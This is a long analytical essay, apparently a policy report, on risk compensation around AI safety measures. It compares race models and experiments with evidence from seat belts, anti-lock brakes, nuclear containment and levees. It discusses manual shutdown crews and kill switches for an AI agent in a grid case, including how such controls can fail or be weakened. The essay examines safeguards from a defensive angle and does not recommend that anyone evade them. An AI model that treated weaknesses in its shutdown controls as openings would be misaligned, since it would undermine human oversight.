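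AI leaders talk more about restraint now. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities to let safety research catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, but companies give up nothing by supporting a slowdown until one of them slows down. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development.

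The objection is much weaker when a regulator must grant approval, because the regulator then supplies the restraint. The company in the grid case may not want to hold back at all, but it must still test the agent for six months and run a twelve-month trial unless the regulator agrees to less. A safety credit would relax those requirements, so it hardly matters whether the company would have been careful without them.

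The same reader also defended safety work on the grounds that much of it helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are, which reduces the chance that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead while everyone else waits. Trammell welcomed this point, since he worries about work that makes a system safer, not work that tells people how risky it is. A new switch is the kind of work he worries about, while tests and drills mainly inform people about risk.

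### What competition adds

A lone developer in Trammell's model can slow down without losing anything to a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two hostile states racing to use a risky technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time, until it can use it without risk. Before then it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states, but losing the race hurts only the loser, by an amount called enmity.

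In one of their examples enmity is fairly low and one state starts slightly ahead. The states' behaviour depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time somebody uses it:

- Above about 20 percent, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before the leader has mastered the technology, they use only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but both states would use the most powerful version if they drew level.
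- Below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at once.

With the example's other settings, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent if the most powerful version of the technology has a 21 percent risk, and about 17 percent if it has a 16 percent risk. Researchers who lowered that version's risk by five percentage points would therefore roughly quadruple the overall chance of disaster. These figures also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour open to them.

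Below 17 percent, the states have already given up all their caution, so any further improvement reduces the overall risk. But even at 5 percent, the lowest figure the example allows, the overall risk is about 5 percent, slightly higher than when the technology was dangerous enough to make both states wait. Bitter rivals give up their caution sooner, so safety work between them is more likely to help. However, Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity never makes the race safer.

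Gan gets a much smaller offset by starting with companies that are already racing. In his model, three AI labs split their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and the first to reach very advanced AI has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The starting risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure from a published scenario that Gan treats as an illustration. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising capability research's share of their computing power from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

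Trammell also considers labs under a common rule that sets the best pace for all of them together. They go extremely slowly, using 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research. The same safety improvement makes it optimal for them to raise that share to 0.22 percent, nearly four times as much. The risk still falls slightly, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. This fits his argument that the response is strongest where people are holding back the most.

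### Making a race safer, or making safety faster

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it matters how a safeguard makes AI safer. Two firms each choose how quickly to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate of its own. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If racing ahead is dangerous enough, self-interested firms can keep pace with safety knowledge without being forced to, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. If racing ahead is not very dangerous, racing is the only stable outcome.

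A safeguard that makes it less dangerous to get ahead of safety can therefore remove the firms' reason not to do so. In one example, a single number summarising the danger of racing is 0.9, and firms can sustain a safe pace if it is at least 0.5. A safeguard that removed two thirds of the danger, however far ahead of safety the firms got, would lower the number to about 0.39. Firms that could have avoided all risk would instead race, and run a substantial risk for as long as they survived.

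But Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety knowledge makes a safe pace easier to sustain. Firms that keep pace with safety knowledge can then grow faster, so they gain less by racing. This qualifies the idea that safety work encourages recklessness, but it gives little reassurance about chokepoints, because a crew at a substation doesn't improve anyone's understanding of AI systems. If the crew is effective, it makes moving ahead of that understanding less dangerous, and that favours racing.

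The effect of a safety rule also depends on whom it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can backfire, but a suitable standard for both can improve both safety and performance. A duty to keep manual switches would usually fall on the firm running the AI system, so a regulator that relied on that duty alone could end up with the kind of rule that can backfire.

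### A race experiment in which risk hardly mattered

All these models assume that competitors notice how much risk they face and adjust to it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption on people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

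Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see their own risk on the screen throughout.

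The 338 people in the analysis chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. (A caption in the paper reverses the direction of the effect.) The comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, between 60 and 90 percent, showed no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices.

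The players responded to risk weakly, if at all. The evidence that they did comes from the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. The difference between that group and the others is only just statistically significant, and the groups were not alike, since 67 of the 97 people in the 10 percent group were from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60 percent group. When the researchers controlled for such differences and for earlier events in each race, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant.

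Even if the difference is real, it implies very little compensation. The average player's choices led to a setback risk, if they won, of about 51 percent with a 90 percent maximum and 6.4 percent with a 10 percent maximum. The second figure would have been 5.6 percent if people had played Unsafe no more often than with the 90 percent maximum, so the extra Unsafe choices cancelled less than 2 percent of the benefit. Trammell's developer would have cancelled far more of it, because the developer had been holding back and these players mostly had not. The researchers calculated that with a 90 percent maximum, the only stable choice among four simple strategies was to start with Safe and then copy the other player. Two people doing that would never play Unsafe, but the real players did so in more than half of their choices.

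Players paid much more attention to each other. In the simpler statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. That result depends on which other factors the analysis includes and on what the player did in the previous round. Both results came from exploratory analysis, and neither proves cause and effect.

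The experiment is only a rough guide to how developers would respond to a new safeguard. No player saw the risk fall partway through, as it would when a company installs a switch, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But if developers copy each other as readily as these players seem to have done, rivals that see a company cut its testing after receiving a safety credit may cut their own, even if they have no switch. A calculation that covers only the applicant's system would leave out this added risk.

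## Predicting how individuals respond, from road safety

Researchers have probably studied drivers' responses to new safeguards more closely than anyone else's. Since the 1960s, governments have required safer cars, engineers have estimated how many lives each change should save if nobody drove differently, and officials have counted the deaths. When a safeguard saves fewer lives than predicted, drivers may have started taking more risks, or the engineers may have been too optimistic. Much of the research is an argument about which explanation is right.

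### Peltzman's claim and the replies

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether these had saved lives. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, he estimated how deaths varied with income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, then projected how many people would have died without the new rules. Actual deaths were no lower than his projection. More pedestrians were dying, which offset the gain for people inside cars, and accidents that damaged property had also increased. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto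 safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. A safer car makes each bit of intensity less risky, so drivers choose more of it. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) points out that this theory doesn't predict how much of the safety benefit drivers will give up. Someone can therefore accept the theory and still reject Peltzman's finding that they gave up all of it. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published the same year as that finding, is more guarded and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

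The finding depends heavily on the projection. If deaths would have risen faster without the rules than Peltzman assumed, the rules saved lives that his method could not detect. Critics who reanalysed his data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules began. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted his conclusion with several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of compensation.

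Vrolix also describes a study by Crandall and Graham, who extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. This result is more believable than Peltzman's, partly because US road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, mostly due to vehicle standards.

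### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a level of risk they are willing to accept, and they adjust their behavior to keep the risk they feel close to that target. If new brakes make a car feel safer than the driver's target, he speeds up or pays less attention until it no longer does. If Wilde is right, a safety measure can have only a temporary effect unless it changes the target, for example by rewarding people for driving without a crash.

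Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, because drivers felt in danger and took great care, but Vrolix reports that accident rates were back to their old level within a year. This is good evidence that people respond to how dangerous a road feels, but poor evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Driving on the right isn't inherently safer, so anyone would expect accidents to return to normal once drivers got used to it.

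The long fall in deaths is a problem for the theory, but a defender has two replies. The first is that the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) accepts that a safety measure could lower accidents per mile, as it would if people used the extra safety to travel faster. That doesn't explain why deaths per person halved, since Americans did not halve their time on the road. The second reply is that the target must have fallen. But the theory gives no way to measure the target separately, so a defender can explain any lasting improvement this way after the fact.

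The evidence does not support a claim as strong as Wilde's theory. Applied to an AI approval, the theory would imply that no switch, crew or test could make a lasting difference unless the developer also became less willing to take risks.

### Seat-belt laws and the people outside the car

A seat belt lowers a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in an accident by 40 to 50 percent, according to research that Vrolix summarises. It doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists. If their deaths rise after a seat-belt law, it is probably because belted drivers have become less careful.

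Two of the larger studies in Vrolix's review found such a rise. Harvey and Durbin used monthly British figures from 1969 to 1984, which included almost two years under the law that took effect in January 1983. Evans and Graham combined data for all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987, when some states had passed laws and others had not.

| Study | People in cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
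| Harvey and Durbin, Britain | 23% fewer drivers killed or seriously hurt | 7.8% more deaths | 13.4% more deaths |
| Evans and Graham, United States | about 8% fewer deaths | 8.7% more deaths | 14.3% more deaths |

The American increases are for states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Motorcyclists' deaths in those states rose by 3.4 percent. Harvey and Durbin cautioned that something other than the law might have caused their result. Britain brought in breath tests for alcohol at about the same time, which makes it harder to credit seat belts with the whole improvement for drivers.

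The percentages make the harm to people outside the car look larger than it was, because far more people die inside cars. Suppose 1,000 car occupants, 200 pedestrians, 100 motorcyclists and 25 cyclists die each year in a region. If all the American percentages applied, the law would save 80 people in cars and cause about 24 other deaths, offsetting roughly 30 percent of the gain. The law would still be well worth having, but some pedestrians would die because drivers were better protected.

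Other results are much less consistent. Garbacz found little or no compensation when he re-estimated Peltzman's model, but later found it in seat-belt data. In New Zealand, the estimated effect of belt use on all road deaths was about half its effect on occupants' deaths. Calkins and Zlatoper compared 48 US states in 1988 and 1997 and found that those with seat-belt laws tended to have more deaths in total. That comparison is weak, because states with dangerous roads may have been more willing to pass a law.

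Alma Cohen and Liran Einav dealt with this problem more carefully in 2003. They followed US states over time, used data on actual belt use, and allowed for the possibility that death rates also influenced belt use. They concluded that the laws clearly saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. A safeguard can therefore deliver much less benefit than officially estimated without any risk compensation.

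Researchers have also watched drivers directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Observers in both provinces measured speed, following distance, and how drivers behaved at amber lights and when turning across traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both places, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

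An experiment in the Netherlands found the opposite among people who normally refused to wear seat belts. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* reports that they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they buckled up at an experimenter's request. The researcher who describes the experiment there is convinced that risk compensation is real but doesn't think it cancels the benefit of protective equipment. The experiment suggests that people who accept a safeguard only because someone makes them may respond differently from those who choose it. A regulator might see the same difference between a developer that wanted a shutdown crew and one that hired it to get approval.

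### The Munich taxis and other tests of anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe testing this prediction on the road. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983.

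The two groups crashed about equally often, though in different ways. From 1985 to 1986, the researchers also studied how the drivers accelerated and behaved, and what they thought of the brakes. They identified six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer. Another was overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions, which is false reassurance.

Random assignment gives this study the strongest design here, because careful drivers could not choose the safer cabs. But the study shows only that the brakes did not reduce crashes overall. The evidence on why is weaker, since the researchers collected most of it after the crashes. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and can earn more by driving faster, so ordinary motorists may respond less to the brakes.

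US crash data were similarly disappointing. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) describe an early analysis in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 24 percent fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads but 28 percent more fatal crashes in which a single car left the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, ran a series of studies to find out why.

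An earlier experiment by Smiley and Rochford had supported risk compensation. They put 80 drivers on a closed course, half of them with anti-lock brakes. Those who had been told about the benefits of the brakes and had practised emergency stops drove faster. NHTSA looked for the same effect on public roads. It measured the speed of passing cars with a laser gun and used licence plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

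Mazzae and colleagues then lent instrumented cars to twelve people with long commutes for two months, with the anti-lock brakes working during only one of those months. The brakes had no significant effect on speed, following distance, acceleration or lane changes. The method was sensitive enough to detect differences between younger and older drivers, but twelve drivers are too few to rule out a modest change, and these drivers knew that cameras were recording them.

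A national survey by NHTSA suggested a simpler reason why people might not compensate. Eighteen percent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and many who had heard of them did not know what the brakes did. Mazzae and colleagues reasonably ask how people could adapt to something they knew so little about. But some owners were overconfident and thought the brakes let them follow other cars more closely.

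Other explanations do not involve risk-taking. When NHTSA suddenly moved a dummy car into drivers' path on a dry track, only 32 percent of them braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes. On loose gravel, the system lengthened stopping distances by an average of 27 percent. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older people driving cars with anti-lock brakes and suspected that something about the system kept them from benefiting, even when they understood it. Results also improved later, and by 2000 NHTSA's crash data showed a benefit for every type of crash except side impacts.

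This matters for physical chokepoints because a crew that cuts the power also has to do something unusual in an emergency. If a shutdown arrangement works less well than expected, a reviewer should find out whether the crew could use it properly before concluding that the developer took more risks.

### Racing, helmets and partial automation

The clearest signs of compensation come from professional racing. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. After Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001, NASCAR made a head and neck restraint compulsory, and Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) found that accidents then increased. Racing drivers have more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, because they can win more races and prize money rather than just save a few minutes. Trammell's model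 predicts a larger response from people who have more to gain.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* briefly reviews the evidence on bicycle helmets, which is mixed. One study found no effect on cyclists' speed, and another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. A survey found that people who always wore a helmet took more risks, but this can't show that the helmet was the reason. A review that combined many studies found that helmets reduced injuries and found only limited evidence of harmful effects.

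In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that the study was testing an eye tracker, which was attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking, even though a helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a safeguard could make people bolder about risks it doesn't protect them from. That inference rests on one laboratory result, so a reviewer shouldn't give it much weight.

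Walker had earlier found that other people may respond to a helmet too. He measured about 2,500 vehicles overtaking a cyclist in England, and they left 8.5 centimetres less room on average when the cyclist wore a helmet. Other researchers doubt that this made the cyclist less safe, because drivers usually left more than a metre. But if drivers relied on the helmet, the risk of injury fell on the cyclist rather than on them. A developer's customers could likewise become less careful after hearing that a crew can cut the power.

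Partial automation is a closer comparison for staff who supervise an AI system, because the car does much of the driving while a person is supposed to watch. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed twenty drivers for about four weeks. By the end, those whose cars could steer within a lane were much more likely to take both hands off the wheel or look at a phone than when the cars were new to them. Such inattention can be deadly. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Drivers may stop paying attention because watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes is boring, rather than because they choose to take more risk. The study suggests that a trial lasting a few days would miss much of the change in their behavior.

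### How large an offset to expect

The research suggests that people sometimes compensate but usually keep most of the safety benefit. Most estimates put the offset below half of that benefit, and several good studies find no offset. Full compensation, which Wilde predicted, is rare. When people do compensate, much of the harm often falls on those outside the car, as it would on local residents in the grid case.

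The offset depends on how often the safeguard fails as well as on how people behave, so we shouldn't assume that a shutdown crew would have the 30 percent offset that was plausible for seat belts. Pedestrian deaths are a better guide to drivers' behaviour, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Suppose the 8.7 percent rise in the American study means that driving became 8.7 percent more dangerous, and that a new switch makes a developer's behaviour more dangerous by the same amount.

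| How often the switch fails | Offset if the chance of needing it rises by 8.7% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 78% |

A small increase in risk-taking that hardly matters with a good safeguard cancels most of the benefit of a poor one. The planned power cut in the grid case is probably a poor safeguard, near the bottom of the table, because the generators would keep the agent running. The fact that drivers usually respond only slightly is therefore not very reassuring. Few road studies could reliably detect a change of a few percent, and a regulator watching a single AI company would have much less data.

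### Hedlund's conditions, applied to an AI developer

An average also hides large differences between safeguards. In a 2000 lecture on preventing injuries, Hedlund reviewed the evidence for and against risk compensation and proposed four conditions for expecting it. People must notice the safeguard, be affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be able to change it. If any of these is missing, they are unlikely to compensate. These are rules of thumb from research on individuals, so a reviewer can use them to decide where to look for compensation but not to estimate its size.

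Some car features seem to change drivers' behaviour more than others because drivers notice them more. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster but a shatterproof windscreen does not. An AI company that pays for crews at a chokepoint and describes them in its application has noticed them. But the engineers who train the model may never think about a substation, much as some drivers didn't know what brakes they had. The managers who decide how much testing to do are therefore the most likely to compensate. AI's general dependence on chip factories and repair workers may influence them less, because no company has to pay for it as a safety measure.

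A safeguard can change how a task feels or how much risk people think they face. Brakes do both every day, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. Several studies in Vrolix's review find more compensation for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce injuries. Sagberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), which compared the two kinds among taxi drivers.

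A crew that cuts the power is more like an airbag. It doesn't make an AI system easier to build or run, and nobody feels its effect on a normal day. A company could still compensate for the crew, because it doesn't need to feel safer in the way a driver does. Its staff can include the crew in a risk assessment, calculate a lower expected loss, and use the result to argue for a shorter trial. Because the crew is rarely needed, they won't learn from everyday experience if their calculation is wrong.

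The company in the grid case clearly has a reason to change its behaviour, since the five changes it wants would let it earn money sooner and save on wages. Its position is closer to the racing driver's than to the commuter's. But Bjoernskau stresses in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers need both a motive and some way to act on it.

Of these conditions, a regulator has the most direct control over the last. Hedlund expects little compensation where behaviour is tightly controlled, and notes that drivers usually have a lot of freedom because the police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously. If the regulator keeps all five requirements in force and checks that the company follows them, the company can't use the switches as a reason to drop any of them. If the regulator grants the safety credit, it lets the company compensate in those five ways.

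Even a strict regulator can't control everything testers do. It can require six months of alignment testing, but it can't easily ensure that the testers are curious. If they think a crew would catch any real problem, they could run easier tests or dismiss odd results more quickly. The regulator should look for compensation in these less visible choices, just as seat belt researchers had to look at pedestrians.

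### Child-resistant caps and mistaken belief

Hedlund's conditions predict whether people will respond to a safeguard, even one that doesn't work. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that separates how safe people are from how safe they feel. If better visibility at a junction increases drivers' feeling of safety much more than their actual safety, they may speed up so much that accidents increase. Overall safety improves when actual safety rises more than the feeling of safety, and worsens when the feeling rises more.

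The economist Kip Viscusi thought something similar had happened with medicines. In the early 1970s, the US government required child-resistant caps on aspirin. Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no sign that the caps had reduced aspirin poisonings among young children beyond the existing downward trend. Many of the poisonings involved bottles that somebody had left open, since the caps are a nuisance for adults too. Poisonings from other painkillers that did not yet require the caps also increased. Viscusi thought the caps had lulled parents into being less careful with medicines in general.

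The poisoning figures can't show what parents were thinking. Gregory Rodgers later estimated, in 1996, that the caps had cut young children's deaths from prescription medicines by nearly half. So Viscusi's result doesn't show that caps failed overall, but it does identify two ways a safeguard can lose its benefit, both mostly missing from the road studies.

People sometimes disable a safeguard because it gets in their way, as when they leave the cap off a medicine bottle that is hard to open. The grid company must send a crew to a substation every time it operates a switch, and sooner or later a manager will propose a remote control for routine work. If the company installed one, the application would still describe the switches as manual. An inspector who visited the substations could easily discover the change.

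The other is that confidence can spread to things the safeguard doesn't protect. Suppose the grid company later buys a second AI agent to plan repairs and runs it in a distant data centre that its crews cannot reach. Staff who have been assured for years that people keep final control may ask fewer questions about the new agent, even though that assurance never covered it. The regulator can reduce this risk by naming in the approval the specific system and equipment that the crews can shut down.

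## Predicting how companies and regulators respond, from industrial safety

Drivers decide for themselves how fast to go, but when an organisation runs something dangerous, one group usually designs the safeguard, another relies on it, and a third approves the result. Throughout the 1960s, companies wanted concessions from US nuclear regulators in return for safeguards. The regulators let them build reactors closer to cities because each reactor would sit inside a strong containment building, and then learned that the building might not hold.

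### Trading distance for a containment building

The US government put its first reactors far from towns to protect people if radioactive material escaped. When designers wanted sites nearer to laboratories and customers, they enclosed the reactor in a containment building, a gas-tight shell of steel or concrete. J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records that almost every US nuclear plant built after 1957 had a containment building to compensate for being closer to people.

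The regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also had the job of promoting nuclear power. It tried but never managed to work out how much distance a containment building could replace. In 1959 its regulatory staff drafted siting rules that relied mainly on distance. The industry and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, objected. The 1962 version was only guidance, and it let companies argue that "engineered safeguards", such as containment and emergency cooling, made up for a site that was too close.

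Consolidated Edison soon made that argument for a site in New York City. In December 1962 it applied to build the world's largest power reactor in Queens, a mile and a half from Central Park. Power lines cost the company about $3 million a mile in the city, so it had a strong reason to avoid a remote site. For a reactor of that size, the AEC's sample calculation gave a minimum distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest large town. Five million people lived or worked within five miles of the Queens site.

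The company offered double containment to make up for the plant's lack of distance from populated areas. Two steel shells would stand inside five and a half feet of reinforced concrete, and pumps would return any leak between the shells to the inside. The company's chairman, Harland Forbes, said that a plant was either safe to build or it wasn't, regardless of whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million.

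Forbes was wrong, because no safeguard works every time. If containment failed in one serious accident in a hundred, building at a site where each failure harmed a hundred times as many people would cancel its whole benefit. The same break-even rule applies to a kill switch, except that here the company adds risk by making an accident worse instead of more likely. A small town is also much easier to evacuate than Queens.

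The AEC's staff ran a computer study and found that people nearby could receive too much radiation even if every safeguard worked as planned. The company withdrew in January 1964, saying that it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the advisory committee said that this reason did not fit the company's earlier argument for the site, which had been based on the cost of power lines.

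### A limit that nobody wrote down

A year later Boston Edison proposed a large reactor nine miles from the centre of Boston. The regulatory staff asked the commissioners to rule out big cities until engineers had more experience with the new safeguards, which the staff thought would take about ten years. The commissioners refused. They were also hoping that Congress would renew the government's insurance for nuclear accidents, which made the subject awkward. Calling reactors safe enough for cities would have implied that the industry hardly needed the insurance, but ruling cities out would have meant the AEC publicly admitting that reactors were not safe enough.

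The staff therefore enforced a limit without publishing one. They privately told Boston Edison that they would not approve its proposed site, and the company moved its reactor to Plymouth. After a second reactor won approval at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, the staff agreed to oppose any large reactor with more people living nearby than Indian Point had. They used this test to turn down a site 17 miles from Philadelphia.

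The limit held fairly well, but it slipped. The next benchmark was Zion, between Chicago and Milwaukee, which the staff approved largely because it resembled Indian Point. The two sites had almost the same number of people within four miles, but Zion had about 29 percent more within ten miles, according to counts from different years. The staff did ask for extra filters at Zion, and they then judged later applications against both sites.

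This is partial compensation by a regulator. The AEC accepted less distance between reactors and population centers in exchange for containment, and its staff stopped companies from reducing that distance further. In Trammell's model of a single developer, a cap on capability eventually lets safety work reduce risk again, and the Indian Point limit had a similar effect for reactor sites.

Reactor size had no such limit. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how manufacturers went from reactors of about 200 megawatts, the largest anyone had experience running, to designs of 800 or 1,000 within a few years. They did this mainly to make electricity cheaper, not in response to containment. But they did not enlarge the containment buildings to match, so the margin of safety shrank while every application still listed the same safeguard.

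### What a melted core could do to the building

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to replace the water, or the fuel melts. Experts had always known this could happen. They were confident that a small reactor's containment would hold even if the molten fuel burned through the steel vessel around it, but by 1966 they were no longer confident about large reactors. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor into the ground, which they called the "China syndrome", or react with water and cause a steam explosion.

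The advisory committee raised the problem that summer while reviewing applications for a second reactor at Indian Point and a third at Dresden, Illinois. Neither manufacturer knew a sure way to deal with a melted core. Both offered better emergency cooling, and at Indian Point Westinghouse added a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel tank meant to stop molten fuel. The committee decided to approve both plants and to send the AEC a letter setting out its doubts about core melting.

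The commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. According to the NRC's history, they feared that the public would misunderstand it and that the industry would suffer. Some committee members protested that they had voted for the two plants on the understanding that the letter would be sent. But the committee gave way, partly because the AEC promised a task force on emergency cooling. The approvals stood, and the public did not see the committee's strongest statement of its doubts.

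In October 1967, the task force reported that a core meltdown was improbable and emergency cooling reliable, but it accepted that containment could fail if the cooling did. Walker and Wellock call this a milestone, because the AEC had treated containment as a final and independent line of defence.

The AEC then tried harder to prevent meltdowns. It asked for better emergency cooling in new plants and told the owners of older ones, some of which had almost none, to review their systems urgently. General Electric asked for a safety credit in return. One of its vice-presidents suggested that if accidents were going to be less likely, the AEC could allow "compensating adjustments" to the safeguards that limited the damage. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, refused, saying that plants would need both kinds of safeguard until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

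That was a sound decision, but emergency cooling had barely been tested either. The advisory committee's chairman had warned in 1963 that companies were using safeguards to justify otherwise unacceptable sites, and had called for realistic experiments. The AEC planned to build a test reactor and deliberately cause a loss of coolant in it, and hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By the summer of 1965 the key experiment had slipped to 1969, and it later slipped again. When researchers ran small preliminary tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, against twelve feet in a real reactor, so the result proved little about real plants. The AEC still tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw its work.

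None of this shows that containment did more harm than good. In the worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted and the containment building kept nearly all of the dangerous material inside. There have been too few serious accidents to measure how much building plants closer to people reduced that benefit. The history does show that the AEC gave credit for a safeguard before anyone had tested it properly, and that the credit was hard to withdraw, because engineers could add pumps to a plant after 1967 but couldn't move it away from its neighbors.

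### Building behind levees

Floods happen far more often than meltdowns, so levees offer better evidence about total harm. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood losses resulted largely from human decisions. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land, stops the ordinary floods that used to discourage building. People then put up houses and factories behind it, and a flood large enough to overtop the levee destroys much more than it would have before.

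The break-even rule also applies to levees. If a levee reduces flooding from once every ten years to once every hundred, its benefit is gone once ten times as much property stands behind it. That is a lot of building, but a growing city could do it over several decades.

Recent measurements support the first half of White's argument. Ding and colleagues (2023) found that urban growth on US floodplains sped up after levees were built, and did so more than in the surrounding counties. They also found that this pattern later reversed, so the levee effect isn't inevitable. The levees may not have caused all of the extra growth, since governments tend to protect places they already expect to grow.

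Ferdous and colleagues (2020) studied deaths as well as buildings in seven areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where some stretches have had much better flood protection than others since the 1960s. Population had grown fastest in the best-protected areas. In the 2017 floods, a smaller share of people died in the less protected areas, which may be because people who are used to floods prepare for them better. But seven areas and one flood season are weak evidence, and the areas differed in other ways.

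Levees are a closer match for AI approvals than seat belts in that the people who add the risk are often not the ones who rely on the safeguard. An engineer designs a levee to protect farmland, and twenty years later a council approves a housing estate there. Each decision can look reasonable at the time, and nobody has to recalculate the total risk. A physical chokepoint that was adequate for one AI system could likewise end up having to protect people from several larger ones.

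### The miners' safety lamp

People often cite the safety lamp as a case in which total harm rose. Humphry Davy designed his lamp in 1815 to stop miners' flames from igniting the gas in coal mines. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents in the mines of Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp came into use and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee attributed the rise to a large increase in output and to mine owners using the lamp to work seams that had been too full of gas to mine.

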